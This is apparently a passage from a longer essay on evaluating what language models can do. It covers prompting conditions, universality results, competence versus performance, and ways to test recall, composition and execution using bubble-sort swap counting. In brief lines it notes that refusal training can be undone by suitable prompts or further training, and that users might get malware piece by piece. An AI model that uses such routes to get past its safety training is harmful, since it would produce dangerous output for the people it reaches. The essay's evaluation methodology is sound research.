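The distinction between trying and succeeding helps explain what different interventions do. Solved examples in a prompt can show the model which task to attempt. Harding and Sharadin argue that asking for written steps does not change what the model attempts but makes it more likely to succeed. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, partly to stop them from producing harmful text. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly makes models less likely to try to produce it, since suitable prompts or a little further training can often bring the behaviour back.

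That example also exposes a weakness. If the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, most people would say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers know the same problem from human cases, such as a person who can dance but gets nervous and flails whenever they try. One fix is to require that there be some other action that the person can take and that would lead to success. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is by the probability of the outputs that would count as doing it.

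The behavioural test can't distinguish between two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions, such as "genuine" understanding and a perfect imitation of it. For some tasks, including translation, almost any change to the wording is relevant, so the half of the test that requires irrelevant changes can't be run. In such cases, Harding and Sharadin recommend also looking at the model's internal computation.

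### What counts as the model

A claim about what a model can do must also specify what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, meaning the function that turns a series of tokens into scores for the next one. They treat the rest of the system as background conditions. But they consider this a convention, and they say evaluators may count as part of the model whatever they hold fixed across all evaluations.

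In the 2023 experiments, software deleted all but the latest state of a trace. The researchers ran the model both with and without this software, so it was a background condition. If a company offered a model only with that software, and every evaluator tested it that way, then under the rule they could treat the model and the software as one system. A hidden system prompt that contains the bubble-sort procedure could become part of the "model" in the same way.

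Oddly, this rule makes a model's boundary depend on the habits of the people testing it. Two laboratories that hold different things fixed could make opposite claims about the same parameters and both be right. This does little harm if each states what it held fixed. Harding and Sharadin use a similar distinction for filters that block harmful output. A model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability to write malware but lacks the ability in that deployment.

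### The triviality problem

Under the common view, a model can do a task if it succeeds under at least one set of conditions. Several mathematical results suggest that such conditions exist for nearly every task a computer can do.

The results concern Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. Some are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine if the tape holds a description of it. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists widely accept, a universal machine can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can.

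Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, got Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to act as the rule table of a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. Ordinary software stored the tape. At each step it gave the model a prompt for the current state, with the current symbol filled in. In state A, for example, the machine moves right whichever symbol it reads, but goes to state B on 0 and stays in state A on 1. The model only had to return the correct one of two instructions. Schuurmans checked all 29 cases. The model easily made mistakes, and Schuurmans couldn't get it to handle "if, then, else" reliably, so the prompts used only "if, then".

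In a follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the external memory. Their system prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro contained 2,027 rules, each giving the output for one pair of symbols. The model received two symbols at a time from the front of a long string, and its output went onto the end. Because only 2,027 inputs could occur, they could test every one, and they turned off the randomness in the model's output so that a computation of any length would be free of errors.

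Universality doesn't take much intelligence. Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that even a 4-gram model, which is a table that looks up the next word from the three words before it, can be universal if it is filled in suitably. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) showed universality for a Llama 4 model and then for untrained networks with random parameters. The untrained networks couldn't follow a written prompt, so the researchers trained a codebook to translate between the universal machine's symbols and each network's inputs and outputs.

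Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a more general theorem about prompts. There is a single transformer Γ such that every computable function φ has a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ with

$\text{readout}(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))) = \varphi(x)$

for every input x on which φ is defined. Here "generate" is the text that the transformer writes, "tokenize" encodes the input, and "readout" extracts the answer. The same prompt has to work for every x. It therefore can't just list the answers, since there can be infinitely many of them and the prompt is finite. Nor can the transformer have memorised all computable functions. Instead, the prompt contains a program, written with a few simple instructions such as "move left", "write 1" and "jump if the symbol is 0", and the transformer runs it. Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer for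 the proof and assumed exact arithmetic, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to any existing model.

If a prompted model is universal, then for every computable task there is a prompt with which the model reliably performs it. On the common view, the model can therefore do every computable task, including those nobody has ever seen it do, and so can a 4-gram table. Lewandowski and colleagues accept a version of this conclusion. They argue that, in principle, an evaluator can blame any failure to get a behaviour out of a model on not having found the right prompt.

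Limits on time and memory solve part of the problem. In the construction by Schuurmans and colleagues, moving one step to the right on a simulated tape takes n(n − 1)² + 3n calls to the model, where n is the length of the string, or 980,400 calls for a string of 100 symbols. If the background conditions include a realistic budget, most of these prompts no longer count. But a budget doesn't rule out short procedures. The worked trace for bubble sort takes a few hundred words, and it is still unclear whether it shows the model's own ability.

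### When the prompt holds the algorithm

Harding and Sharadin note that evaluators could rig the background conditions, for example with a prompt that lets the model succeed by repeating what the user told it. They argue that their conditional analysis excludes such prompts, because the model is then trying to repeat something rather than to do X.

Whether the behavioural test catches this depends on how the evaluator applies it. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any function from queries to inputs, so a strategy could do the addition itself and turn the query (23, 34) into the input "Say 57". The model would then pass without adding anything, because its answer changes when the query becomes (24, 34) and the input becomes "Say 58", and stays the same when "Output" replaces "Say", as the test requires. To detect this, the evaluator has to keep the query fixed, edit the supplied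 number, and see whether the model repeats the wrong one.

The same kind of edit causes trouble when the prompt contains an algorithm. Suppose a model follows the bubble-sort trace. Its answer changes from 2 to 1 when the list changes from 0, 3, 8, 5, 6 to 0, 3, 5, 8, 6, and stays the same when someone slightly rewords the trace. The model passes, as will any model that correctly executes a correct algorithm, because the result depends only on the query. But if the evaluator reverses the rule in the trace, so that it swaps two neighbours when the left one is smaller, a model that follows the trace will sort the original list in descending order and answer 8 instead of 2. The model then fails, because the edit left the query alone and so counts as irrelevant under Harding and Sharadin's definition.

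The verdict on the worked trace therefore depends on whether the evaluator may edit the procedure. Harding and Sharadin allow only changes that produce inputs the model could receive in deployment, but this answers the question only if the evaluator knows whether users will supply faulty procedures. Requiring the same instructions for every query would exclude the prompt "Say 57" but not the trace. It also wouldn't exclude a list of answers for a small task, since a prompt could give the swap count for each of the 120 possible orders of five numbers.

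It also isn't clear that "following the procedure" and "counting the swaps" are competing explanations. A schoolchild who does long division by a memorised recipe is both following the recipe and dividing. The conditional analysis works well for excluding prompts that supply the answer, but it doesn't clearly exclude prompts that supply the algorithm, which give rise to the triviality problem.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) avoids this problem by defining a capability by average performance over a range of queries and prompts, rather than by whether some prompt works. The average must be well above a baseline, and small changes in wording must not matter. If one prompt in a hundred gives a perfect score and the others give 23%, the average is under 24%, so the exceptional prompt barely raises it. But the evaluator still has to choose the range of prompts, and a range full of worked traces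 would bring the problem back. The paper also calls a capability latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training. If universality is taken literally, prompting can bring out almost any computable capability, so hardly any are absent.

Lewandowski and colleagues suggest comparing models by programmability, meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. On their account, a network can already compute before training, and training makes that power accessible in ordinary language. The history of swap counting fits this account well. In 2023 researchers had to design a trace with great care, whereas a current reasoning model needs only the question. But programmability comes in degrees and depends on who is looking for the prompt, so an evaluator who needs a yes or no still has to say what the prompt may contain.

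### Three narrower claims

"The model can count swaps" can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different test.

One meaning of the claim that a model can do something is that it can solve the problem unaided. The prompt then states the problem and the form of the answer but gives no method. The evaluator should specify whether the model may write out its reasoning or use tools, since either can change the result.

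Another meaning is that the model can execute a procedure for the problem when someone supplies it. To test this, the evaluator should include the trace in the prompt and use lists that differ from the example. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) studies this ability almost in isolation. It describes a transformer trained to run programs in a small general-purpose language, with software managing the text the model had to keep in view. On programs written by people, the model got every token right, even when the traces were up to 60 times longer than those in its training. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the programs, because the claim was only that the model could run them.

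The remaining claim is that someone can use the model to solve the problem. Harding and Sharadin separate this from claims about the model itself. Inexperienced programmers might be able to use a model to create malware that it couldn't create alone, for example by asking for one piece at a time. Conversely, a model might solve a problem that its users can't describe well enough to ask about, or give a right answer that they can't tell from a wrong one. A claim about what people can do with a model therefore needs a description of those people, including what they know and how much time they have.

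The three claims lead to different verdicts on the model from 2023:

| Claim | What the evaluator must specify | Evidence from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The model can count swaps unaided | Wording, tools, whether it may write out steps | None: 27% at best without a trace, against a guessing baseline of 23% |
| The model can execute a supplied procedure for counting swaps | The procedure and the length of the lists | Strong for short lists: 100% with the best trace |
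| A person can use the model to count swaps | The person's knowledge, time and resources | The researchers could, after much work on the prompt; nobody tested other users |

None of these claims implies the others. A reasoning model may solve the problem without help, by counting out-of-order pairs, and still make mistakes when told to write out every step of bubble sort. The model from 2023 could execute the procedure but showed no sign of solving the problem without it. A person who has to write the whole procedure first may be able to count the swaps by hand in less time.

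*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses a similar division to diagnose failures of models that handle images as well as text. It breaks a task into parts and measures success on a part when the prompt supplies correct results for the other parts it depends on, false results, or none. For swap counting, the supplied result could be a list of the out-of-order pairs. A model that gets 40% right without help and 95% with the correct pairs can count the pairs but has trouble finding them. If false pairs push its score below 40%, it is relying on the prompt's results even when they are wrong. If the score stays above 40%, the false pairs still guide it in some useful way. These tests supply only intermediate results, so they don't show whether a model can follow a whole procedure.

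### Fair conditions for people and machines

Claims about models often compare them with people, as in "people can do this and models can't". Psychologists who study children and animals have long worried about such comparisons, because a test may demand abilities other than the one of interest. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect the distinction between competence and performance. As *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises the argument, people and machines often take a test in different ways, so a difference in scores may not reflect a difference in ability.

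In one case, how models compared with people depended on what each was given before the test. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in nested sentences, such as "the keys that the man by the cabinets is holding are rusty". Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) report in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that Lampinen made up for this by putting a few examples in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

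Adding the examples was fair because the people had received something similar. Likewise, giving the model a worked trace for bubble sort is fair if the people in the comparison also get one. Most adults with the trace and a pencil could probably count the swaps in a short list. Giving the trace only to the model would favour the model, just as the original grammar study favoured people.

Human scores also depend on test conditions. *H-ARC* (2024) tested paid internet workers on a set of abstract visual puzzles. It notes that different pay, more time pressure or a broader sample of people could have changed the average score. "Human level" on such a test means the level of the people tested, under those conditions.

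Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied how much the form of a question matters. One way to test a model's grammar is to ask which of two sentences is better and have it answer 1 or 2, but this also requires the model to understand the question and the answer format. Another is to check whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Hu and Frank also compared having a model write its own answer with having it choose between fixed options. In one of their questions, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. A model may give the coat's correct price, $1.50, a higher probability than the tempting answer of $3 and still write something else when asked to write its own answer.

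Across four kinds of task, the more demanding form of the test lowered scores, most of all for models with fewer parameters or less training. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a weak model and a strong one. It can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow, when the larger models have only become better at taking the test.

Hu and Frank distinguish making a test purer from making it easier. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into stories adds a demand for reading comprehension, which isn't the ability being tested. In swap counting, whether supplying a procedure makes the test purer or easier depends on the claim being tested, so the claim has to be stated first. If the claim is that the model can execute a procedure, supplying one makes the test purer because it removes the extra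 demand of finding it. But finding a method is part of the ability to solve the problem unaided, so supplying one makes a test of that ability easier.

Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers distinguish a language model's competence from its performance only when it succeeds. They look for shortcuts and memorised answers behind a success, but tend to conclude from a failure that the model lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this tendency "auxiliary oversight" because it overlooks other possible causes of failure, such as extra demands in the task, too little computation before the answer, and interference between processes in the network. For example, a network trained on a type of arithmetic can learn a general method and still get new problems wrong because memorised answers interfere with it.

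Critics can reply that this makes claims of competence too easy to defend, since almost any failure has some possible outside cause. One example is a dispute about letter puzzles. In a typical puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the model has to change MNO in the same way. Models did well on such puzzles but got worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, and that models did this badly without tools. The lower scores fit both explanations. An evaluator could try to decide between them by testing counting separately, or by giving the models the positions and seeing whether their scores recover.

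Millière and Rathkopf accept such an excuse only if the extra demand lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. They see examining the model's internal processes as the most direct way to check whether the demand caused the failure. But they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions", which raises the triviality problem again. If ideal conditions can include a prompt with a complete algorithm, a universal model is competent at every computable task. The definition needs to limit the help that ideal conditions can include.

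They also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. On their view, a model that has only memorised an enormous table of sums can't add, because the table is no help with new sums, but a model with a general method can, even if no person uses that method. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) similarly warn, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, that using humans as the reference point can distort how researchers interpret machine vision. Earlier work had suggested that feedback mechanisms were necessary for a type of visual reasoning, but they found that this might not be so.

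Millière and Rathkopf deny that a model must resemble people to count as competent. One objection is that people are the natural standard, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they argue that requiring resemblance would settle by definition a question that experiments should answer. For swap counting, a model that counts the out-of-order pairs is as competent as one that sorts the list. It would fail only if the claim were that it can carry out bubble sort.

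## Testing recall, composition and execution separately

To find out why a model gets questions wrong when given no help, an evaluator can ask the same questions under several conditions that each supply a different part of the solution. If the score rises sharply when the prompt names the algorithm, for example, the model had probably learned the algorithm but hadn't used it.

### A ladder of conditions

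For swap counting, the conditions could be these:

| Condition | What the model receives | What a higher score than in the row above suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | The list and the question about swaps of neighbours | | |
| Algorithm named | The same list, with "use bubble sort" | The model knew the algorithm but didn't use it | The bare question was unclear |
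| Pseudocode | The steps of bubble sort in structured plain language | The model couldn't recall the algorithm accurately | The pseudocode makes it clearer what to count |
| Worked trace | A complete run on a different list | The model knew the steps but kept poor records | The example taught the answer format, or led the model to write more |
| One step at a time | Only the current state; software feeds each new state back in | The model loses its place in a long text | The software now does part of the work |
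| Code run on a computer | The bare question and a request for a program, which a computer then runs | The model can find a method but makes mistakes carrying it out | The program calls a ready-made function that does the hard part |

The prompt in the last condition again leaves out the procedure, so a model that can follow steps but doesn't know the algorithm may do worse here than in the row above. This condition therefore needs its own comparison, in which the model writes the same program and works out the output in text.

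A workable test might use 200 random lists of eight different numbers from 0 to 99. There are about 7.5 quadrillion such lists, so the model is unlikely to have seen any of the 200. The answers range from 0 to 28, and a model that always gave the most common one, 14, would score about 9.5%. The guessing baseline for lists of five was about twice as high.

Every condition should use the same 200 lists, each in a new conversation. The evaluator can then look at the lists where two conditions give different results, which is more informative than comparing averages. Suppose the model gets 30 lists right only when the prompt names the algorithm and 10 right only when it doesn't. The score is then 10 percentage points higher with the algorithm named. If naming the algorithm made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about two of every thousand tests.

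The conditions should differ only in the help they give. If the bare question asks for just a number while the prompt with a worked trace lets the model write fifty lines, any improvement may come from the extra room to write rather than the trace. The evaluator should keep the reasoning setting, the token limit and the request for a final answer the same in every condition. Punctuation can matter too. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), models had to count identical symbols in a row. One leading model usually got the number right for up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only for up to 19 separated by section signs (§). An evaluator who formats the lists differently in two conditions could mistake an effect like this for a difference in ability.

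### Recall: new lists and changed rules

Newly generated problems guard against the simplest kind of recall, in which the model has stored the answer to the exact question. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates problems for 44 tasks, from simple sums to Sudoku, picking each one from more than 10¹⁵ possibilities for that task. It makes sure each problem has only one right answer or lists all the right answers, so that a model doesn't lose marks for a valid answer missing from the key. It also skips problems whose solutions would exceed the model's output limit.

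A model that learned bubble sort in training can apply it to any new list, so the evaluator has to change the rule to see whether the model follows the procedure in the prompt or the one it remembers. Suppose the prompt asks for the number of swaps when two neighbours are swapped only if the left number exceeds the right by more than 2. On 0, 3, 8, 5, 6, the model should swap 8 and 5 but not 8 and 6, which differ by only 2. The next pass changes nothing, so the correct answer is 1. An answer of 2 suggests that the model used standard bubble sort, which also swaps 8 and 6.

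Some lists, such as 0, 3, 9, 5, 6, can't show which rule the model followed, because both rules give two swaps. The best lists have a different answer for each method the model might use. Take 5, 4, 2. Standard bubble sort makes three swaps. The changed rule makes none, because no two neighbours differ by more than 2. A model that takes a shortcut and counts the out-of-order pairs that differ by more than 2 will find one, 5 and 2, although these numbers never become neighbours. So an answer of 3 suggests the standard algorithm, 1 suggests the shortcut, and 0 is what the prompt's rule gives. A single answer could be a slip, but slips wouldn't match the same wrong method on list after list. For lists of eight numbers up to 99, a threshold of 2 would change the answer for only about four lists in ten, while a threshold of 20 would change it for nearly all of them.

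A model might also do worse because the changed rule is harder to apply. To check, the evaluator can keep the wording but replace 2 with 0. Swapping when the left number "exceeds the right by more than 0" is standard bubble sort, but it requires the same subtraction at every step. If the model scores high with 0 and low with 2, the subtraction isn't the problem. The model may also have misread the rule, so the evaluator should ask it separately whether it would swap 8 and 6.

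*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) includes a check of this kind. The paper tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks with changed rules, such as adding numbers in base 9 or judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. To check that a model understood base 9, the researchers asked which number follows a given one. The models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently worse than on the normal versions. Some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

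Two further results suggest that memory played a part. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to the familiar base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but left much of it in bases 9, 11 and 16. But models that scored high on the normal tasks usually scored higher on the changed ones too, so they probably also had some general skill. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't make the two versions of a task exactly equal in difficulty.

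Unequal difficulty seems to have affected a better-known test. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school maths problems and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models and took the models' lower scores on the new versions as a sign of weak logical reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, so the test had partly measured arithmetic with larger numbers, and correcting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. The other 12 models may still have been affected, because with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. On the same 100 problems, *Measuring Stability and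 Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that stronger models handled most changes of format and wording well.

More recent studies change the rules of a programming language. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a short program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one version, familiar operators traded meanings, so that + meant subtraction and − meant addition. In another, symbols from a rare ancient script replaced the operators and keywords. These are the percentages of right answers for programs written by people:

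| Model | Normal rules | Operators swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

QwQ could follow the rules when the symbols were new, so a general inability to use written rules doesn't explain its 7% score with swapped operators. The usual meaning of + seems to have interfered. But when the researchers wrote the same rules in a different formal notation, QwQ scored 71% with swapped operators. A score under changed rules depends heavily on how the prompt states them, so an evaluator should try more than one version. Swapping the operators barely lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on these programs, but it lowered the score from 69% to 39% on computer-generated programs that were typically about 800 lines long.

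*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a different set of models, tested only whether they could tell if a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. This time new symbols did more harm than swapped operators. On programs written by people, the typical drop was 32 percentage points with new symbols and 19 with swapped operators. This may be because only one of the five kinds of error in the programs, division by zero, involved an operator that had traded meanings, whereas new symbols also replaced the keywords for leaving or repeating a loop. Before concluding that a model follows a changed rule, an evaluator should check that the right answer depends on the change.

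Models trained to reason at length can also fall back on what they remember. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that o3 and Qwen3-32B used the usual solutions to well-known puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, after small changes had made those solutions wrong. *Phantom Recall* (2025) reports the same failure in all eleven models it tested. Stronger models have come out since, so these results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is now.

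### Composition: the parts and the whole

To test composition, an evaluator asks for each part of a solution separately and then for the combination. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that models can fail a question that combines two facts even when they correctly answer a question about each fact. Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap in 2022. To calculate the gap, an evaluator takes the combined questions for which the model got every part right and finds the share that it still gets wrong.

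A model may know that Hamlet was from Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen, but get the capital of Hamlet's country wrong. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 such pairs of facts. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. With a second wording, it got 14 right, a gap of 30 points. The models' typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark".

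A model that answers directly has to find Denmark and then look up its capital in one pass. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), studies of models' internals suggest that the lower layers do the first step and the upper layers do the second, and that most failures occur in the second. Larger models show clearer signs of having found the linking fact, but they aren't much better at using it.

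*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that the gap shrank from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion, but didn't improve between the 70-billion model and the largest. Written reasoning helped more for OpenAI's models, where the gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini, than for DeepSeek's, where it fell from 41% to 31%. Once a model has written "Denmark", it can read the word back instead of carrying the fact from layer to layer. An evaluator should therefore measure the gap with and without written steps.

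The gap can also look larger than it is. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a single right answer doesn't show that the model knows a fact reliably. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts 80% of the time, independently, and never makes a mistake in combining them. Even when it has answered both single questions correctly, it will get the combined question right only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, which leaves an apparent composition gap of 36%. Asking each single question several times, in different words, would reveal this problem.

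Swap counting requires knowing that the answer equals the number of out-of-order pairs and being able to count those pairs. If a model always knows the fact and counts the pairs correctly in 90% of lists, it should score about 90% on the bare question by combining the two. A score of 40% would suggest that it doesn't combine them. The evaluator should test each part in a separate conversation so that earlier questions don't reveal the method. A high score on the bare question doesn't prove that the model combined the two parts, because it may have sorted the list instead.

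### Execution: scoring every state

To test execution, the evaluator supplies the procedure and checks each state the model writes, as well as the answer. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) does this with short, randomly generated Python functions with very easy steps, such as adding two numbers or removing an item from a list. The prompt contains the function and four worked traces, and the model must write the trace for a new input. The benchmark reports the share of error-free traces and the average number of correct steps before the first error.

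The two measures can give different results for the same model. GPT-4o wrote an average of 112.5 correct steps before its first mistake, out of an average of 125.8, but only 76.4% of its traces were entirely right. It often went wrong close to the end by skipping steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 86.1% of the traces entirely right with its reasoning switched off and 95.1% with it on. Every model did worse on longer traces.

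The number of worked examples also affects accuracy. On the shortest traces, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 49% with two examples to about 75% with 32. On the longest, it peaked at 39% with eight examples and fell to 23% with 32, even though all the examples showed the same function and the prompt still fit in the model's context window. If a model scores lower with worked traces than with pseudocode, the evaluator should try a different number of examples before concluding that traces don't help.

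A mistake in a trace doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a model is counting the swaps bubble sort makes on 0, 3, 8, 5, 6. In the first pass it swaps 8 and 5 but misses the swap of 8 and 6, leaving 0, 3, 5, 8, 6 and a count of one. In the second pass it swaps 8 and 6, bringing the count to two. A third pass changes nothing, and the model answers 2, which is correct. Bubble sort goes over the list repeatedly, so a later pass often repairs a missed swap.

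If the evaluator compares this trace line by line with the correct one, nearly everything after the missed swap is wrong. This score shows whether the model's record is right. If the evaluator instead checks whether each line follows from the one before, only one of the 12 steps is wrong. This score shows how often the model applies the rule correctly. Sun and colleagues stop at the first mistake because it can make all later steps differ from the correct trace.

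Scoring the parts of a state separately also helps. For swap counting, the parts would be the list, the position, the number of swaps and whether the current pass has had one. *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, for the state of a Python program one line later. Without special training, the model picked the right next line 54% of the time, but got the variables right only 27% of the time and the whole state 11% of the time. So it was better at following the order of the program than at keeping track of values. After training to write out traces, it got 78.7% of the final answers right but only 75.5% of the complete traces, so at least three in a hundred right answers came from a faulty trace.

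In the one-step condition, the evaluator can give the model the correct state at every step, which measures how reliable single steps are, or feed back the model's own latest state, which also shows whether it reaches the answer. *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) introduced program trace prompting, which can be used to run single steps. The prompt names each kind of step as if it were a Python function and describes its inputs and outputs. It shows example traces that use these functions but leaves out their code. The model can then write a full trace for a new problem, or the evaluator can ask for the result of just one function.

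Cohen and Cohen tried this with 16 kinds of step whose results an ordinary program could check. The model, a 2024 version of Claude Sonnet, got 97.5% right when the steps came up in a full trace, but 91.0% when it did them in isolation. A common error was continuing past the requested step. A low score for isolated steps may therefore come from the unusual request, and it doesn't set an upper limit on how well the model can do the same steps in context.

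They also found that in 22% of the traces that led to wrong answers, no single step had a wrong result. Most often, the model had copied a value from the wrong place. In swap counting, for example, a model might correctly compare 8 with 5 when it should have compared 8 with 6. An evaluator who checks only the result of the comparison will miss this error, so the score must also cover the choice of numbers.

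### Reasoning in words, simulating code and running code

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked at the top of the ladder. Models usually do better on algorithmic problems when they can write and run a program, but this changes two things at once. The model expresses its solution as code, and a computer carries it out. To separate the two, the study compared three routes:

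| Route | What the model does | What produces the answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Reasons in words, with code forbidden | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | Writes a Python program and works through it in text | The model | 17.37% |
| Executed code | Writes the same program | Python | 48.84% |

The study used 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and planning the shortest round trip. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted each of 1,113 problems three times with each method. The difference between reasoning in words and simulating code was 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61). Running the code added 31.47 points (95% confidence interval 29.20 to 33.71).

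Both code routes use the same program, so the evaluator can also see where they disagree. In 33.08% of the attempts, running the program in Python gave the right answer but the model's simulation of it didn't. In only 1.61%, the model got the right answer even though its program produced a wrong one. The model may have noticed a mistake in the program in those cases, or ignored the program and solved the problem directly. Tong and colleagues conclude that code helps because a computer can run it reliably, and that writing a solution as code made little difference by itself.

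That is a fair reading of the averages, but careless execution may not explain all of the gap. The programs could use scientific libraries, including one for optimisation problems. A program that calls such a library can be correct without spelling out the main algorithm, so a model simulating it doesn't have those steps to follow. On the hardest class of problems, which included optimisation, running the code added 53 points. To test execution more cleanly, the evaluator should ban libraries that solve the problem in one call.

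The models scored zero on all three routes for ten of the 40 tasks, including some sorting tasks. Models like these can write a sorting program, so the required answer format or the scoring may have caused the zeros. When running correct code doesn't raise a score above zero, an evaluator should look at the answers before drawing conclusions about the model.

The study also included two stronger models, each tested on 350 problems. GPT-5.4 got 43% right in words, 41% by simulating code and 54% by running it. Claude Opus 4.6's reported scores were 53%, 73% and 78%, but these exclude many attempts, presumably because the software couldn't read the output. They cover 330 attempts in words, 158 with simulated code and 138 with executed code. The reported scores suggest a large benefit from writing code, but counting all the missing attempts as failures changes them to 50%, 33% and 31%, which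 reverses the order. Neither set of scores is a good measure of what the model can do, so the evaluator would have to fix the format problem and run the test again.

### When the separation fails

When a prompt contains pseudocode for a familiar algorithm such as bubble sort, a model can recognise it after a line or two and use its own version, so a high score doesn't show that it can follow pseudocode in general. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a similar problem with addition tasks. One Gemini Pro model's mistakes didn't follow the pattern the researchers expected, and they suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they rewrote the task as a series of operations on lists of digits, without using the word "addition", the mistakes fitted the pattern. An evaluator can disguise bubble sort in the same way, by describing the comparisons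 and exchanges without mentioning sorting.

Even a correct trace may not show how the model got its answer. Cohen and Cohen demonstrated this with a task in which the model judged whether a sentence about sport was plausible. One step compared the athlete's sport with the sport the action belongs to. When they removed the athlete's sport from this step's inputs, which should have made the comparison impossible, accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 97.4% before. The model had evidently found the missing sport elsewhere in the text, although the step shown in the trace didn't use it.

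Next, they had the model carry out the step without the surrounding text, then put its result back into the trace. The new result agreed with the original only 57% of the time, but the final accuracy still hardly changed, because the model often added another comparison and got that one right. The clearest sign of the intervention was a rise in the average number of steps from 4.30 to 4.65. So an evaluator who changes a trace should check what the model writes next as well as the final answer.

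In swap counting, the evaluator could stop the model after it has swapped 8 and 5, change the swap count in its text from 1 to 3, and let it continue. A model that relies on the written count will add the remaining swap and answer 4. If the model answers 2, it may not have been using the count, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. The text after the change will often show which.

A model can also reach the right answers using a rule that nobody intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked models to state the rules behind visual puzzles. For one puzzle about picking out a single copy of a repeated pattern, o3 gave a complicated procedure based on the shortest repeating section of each row. The procedure worked on all the examples but had nothing to do with the idea the puzzle was meant to test. Such a rule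 is less likely to keep working when the test cases are more varied.

Format errors affect some conditions more than others, because a model that writes a long trace in a fixed layout has many more chances to break the layout than one that writes a single number. In Thimmaiah and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the final values right for 99% of the programs under normal rules, but only 32% of its complete traces were correct. A correct trace had to name every formal rule in the right order, which required much more than tracking the variables. Marinov and colleagues describe a model that correctly found a division error (taking a remainder with zero as the divisor) but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23 and got no credit.

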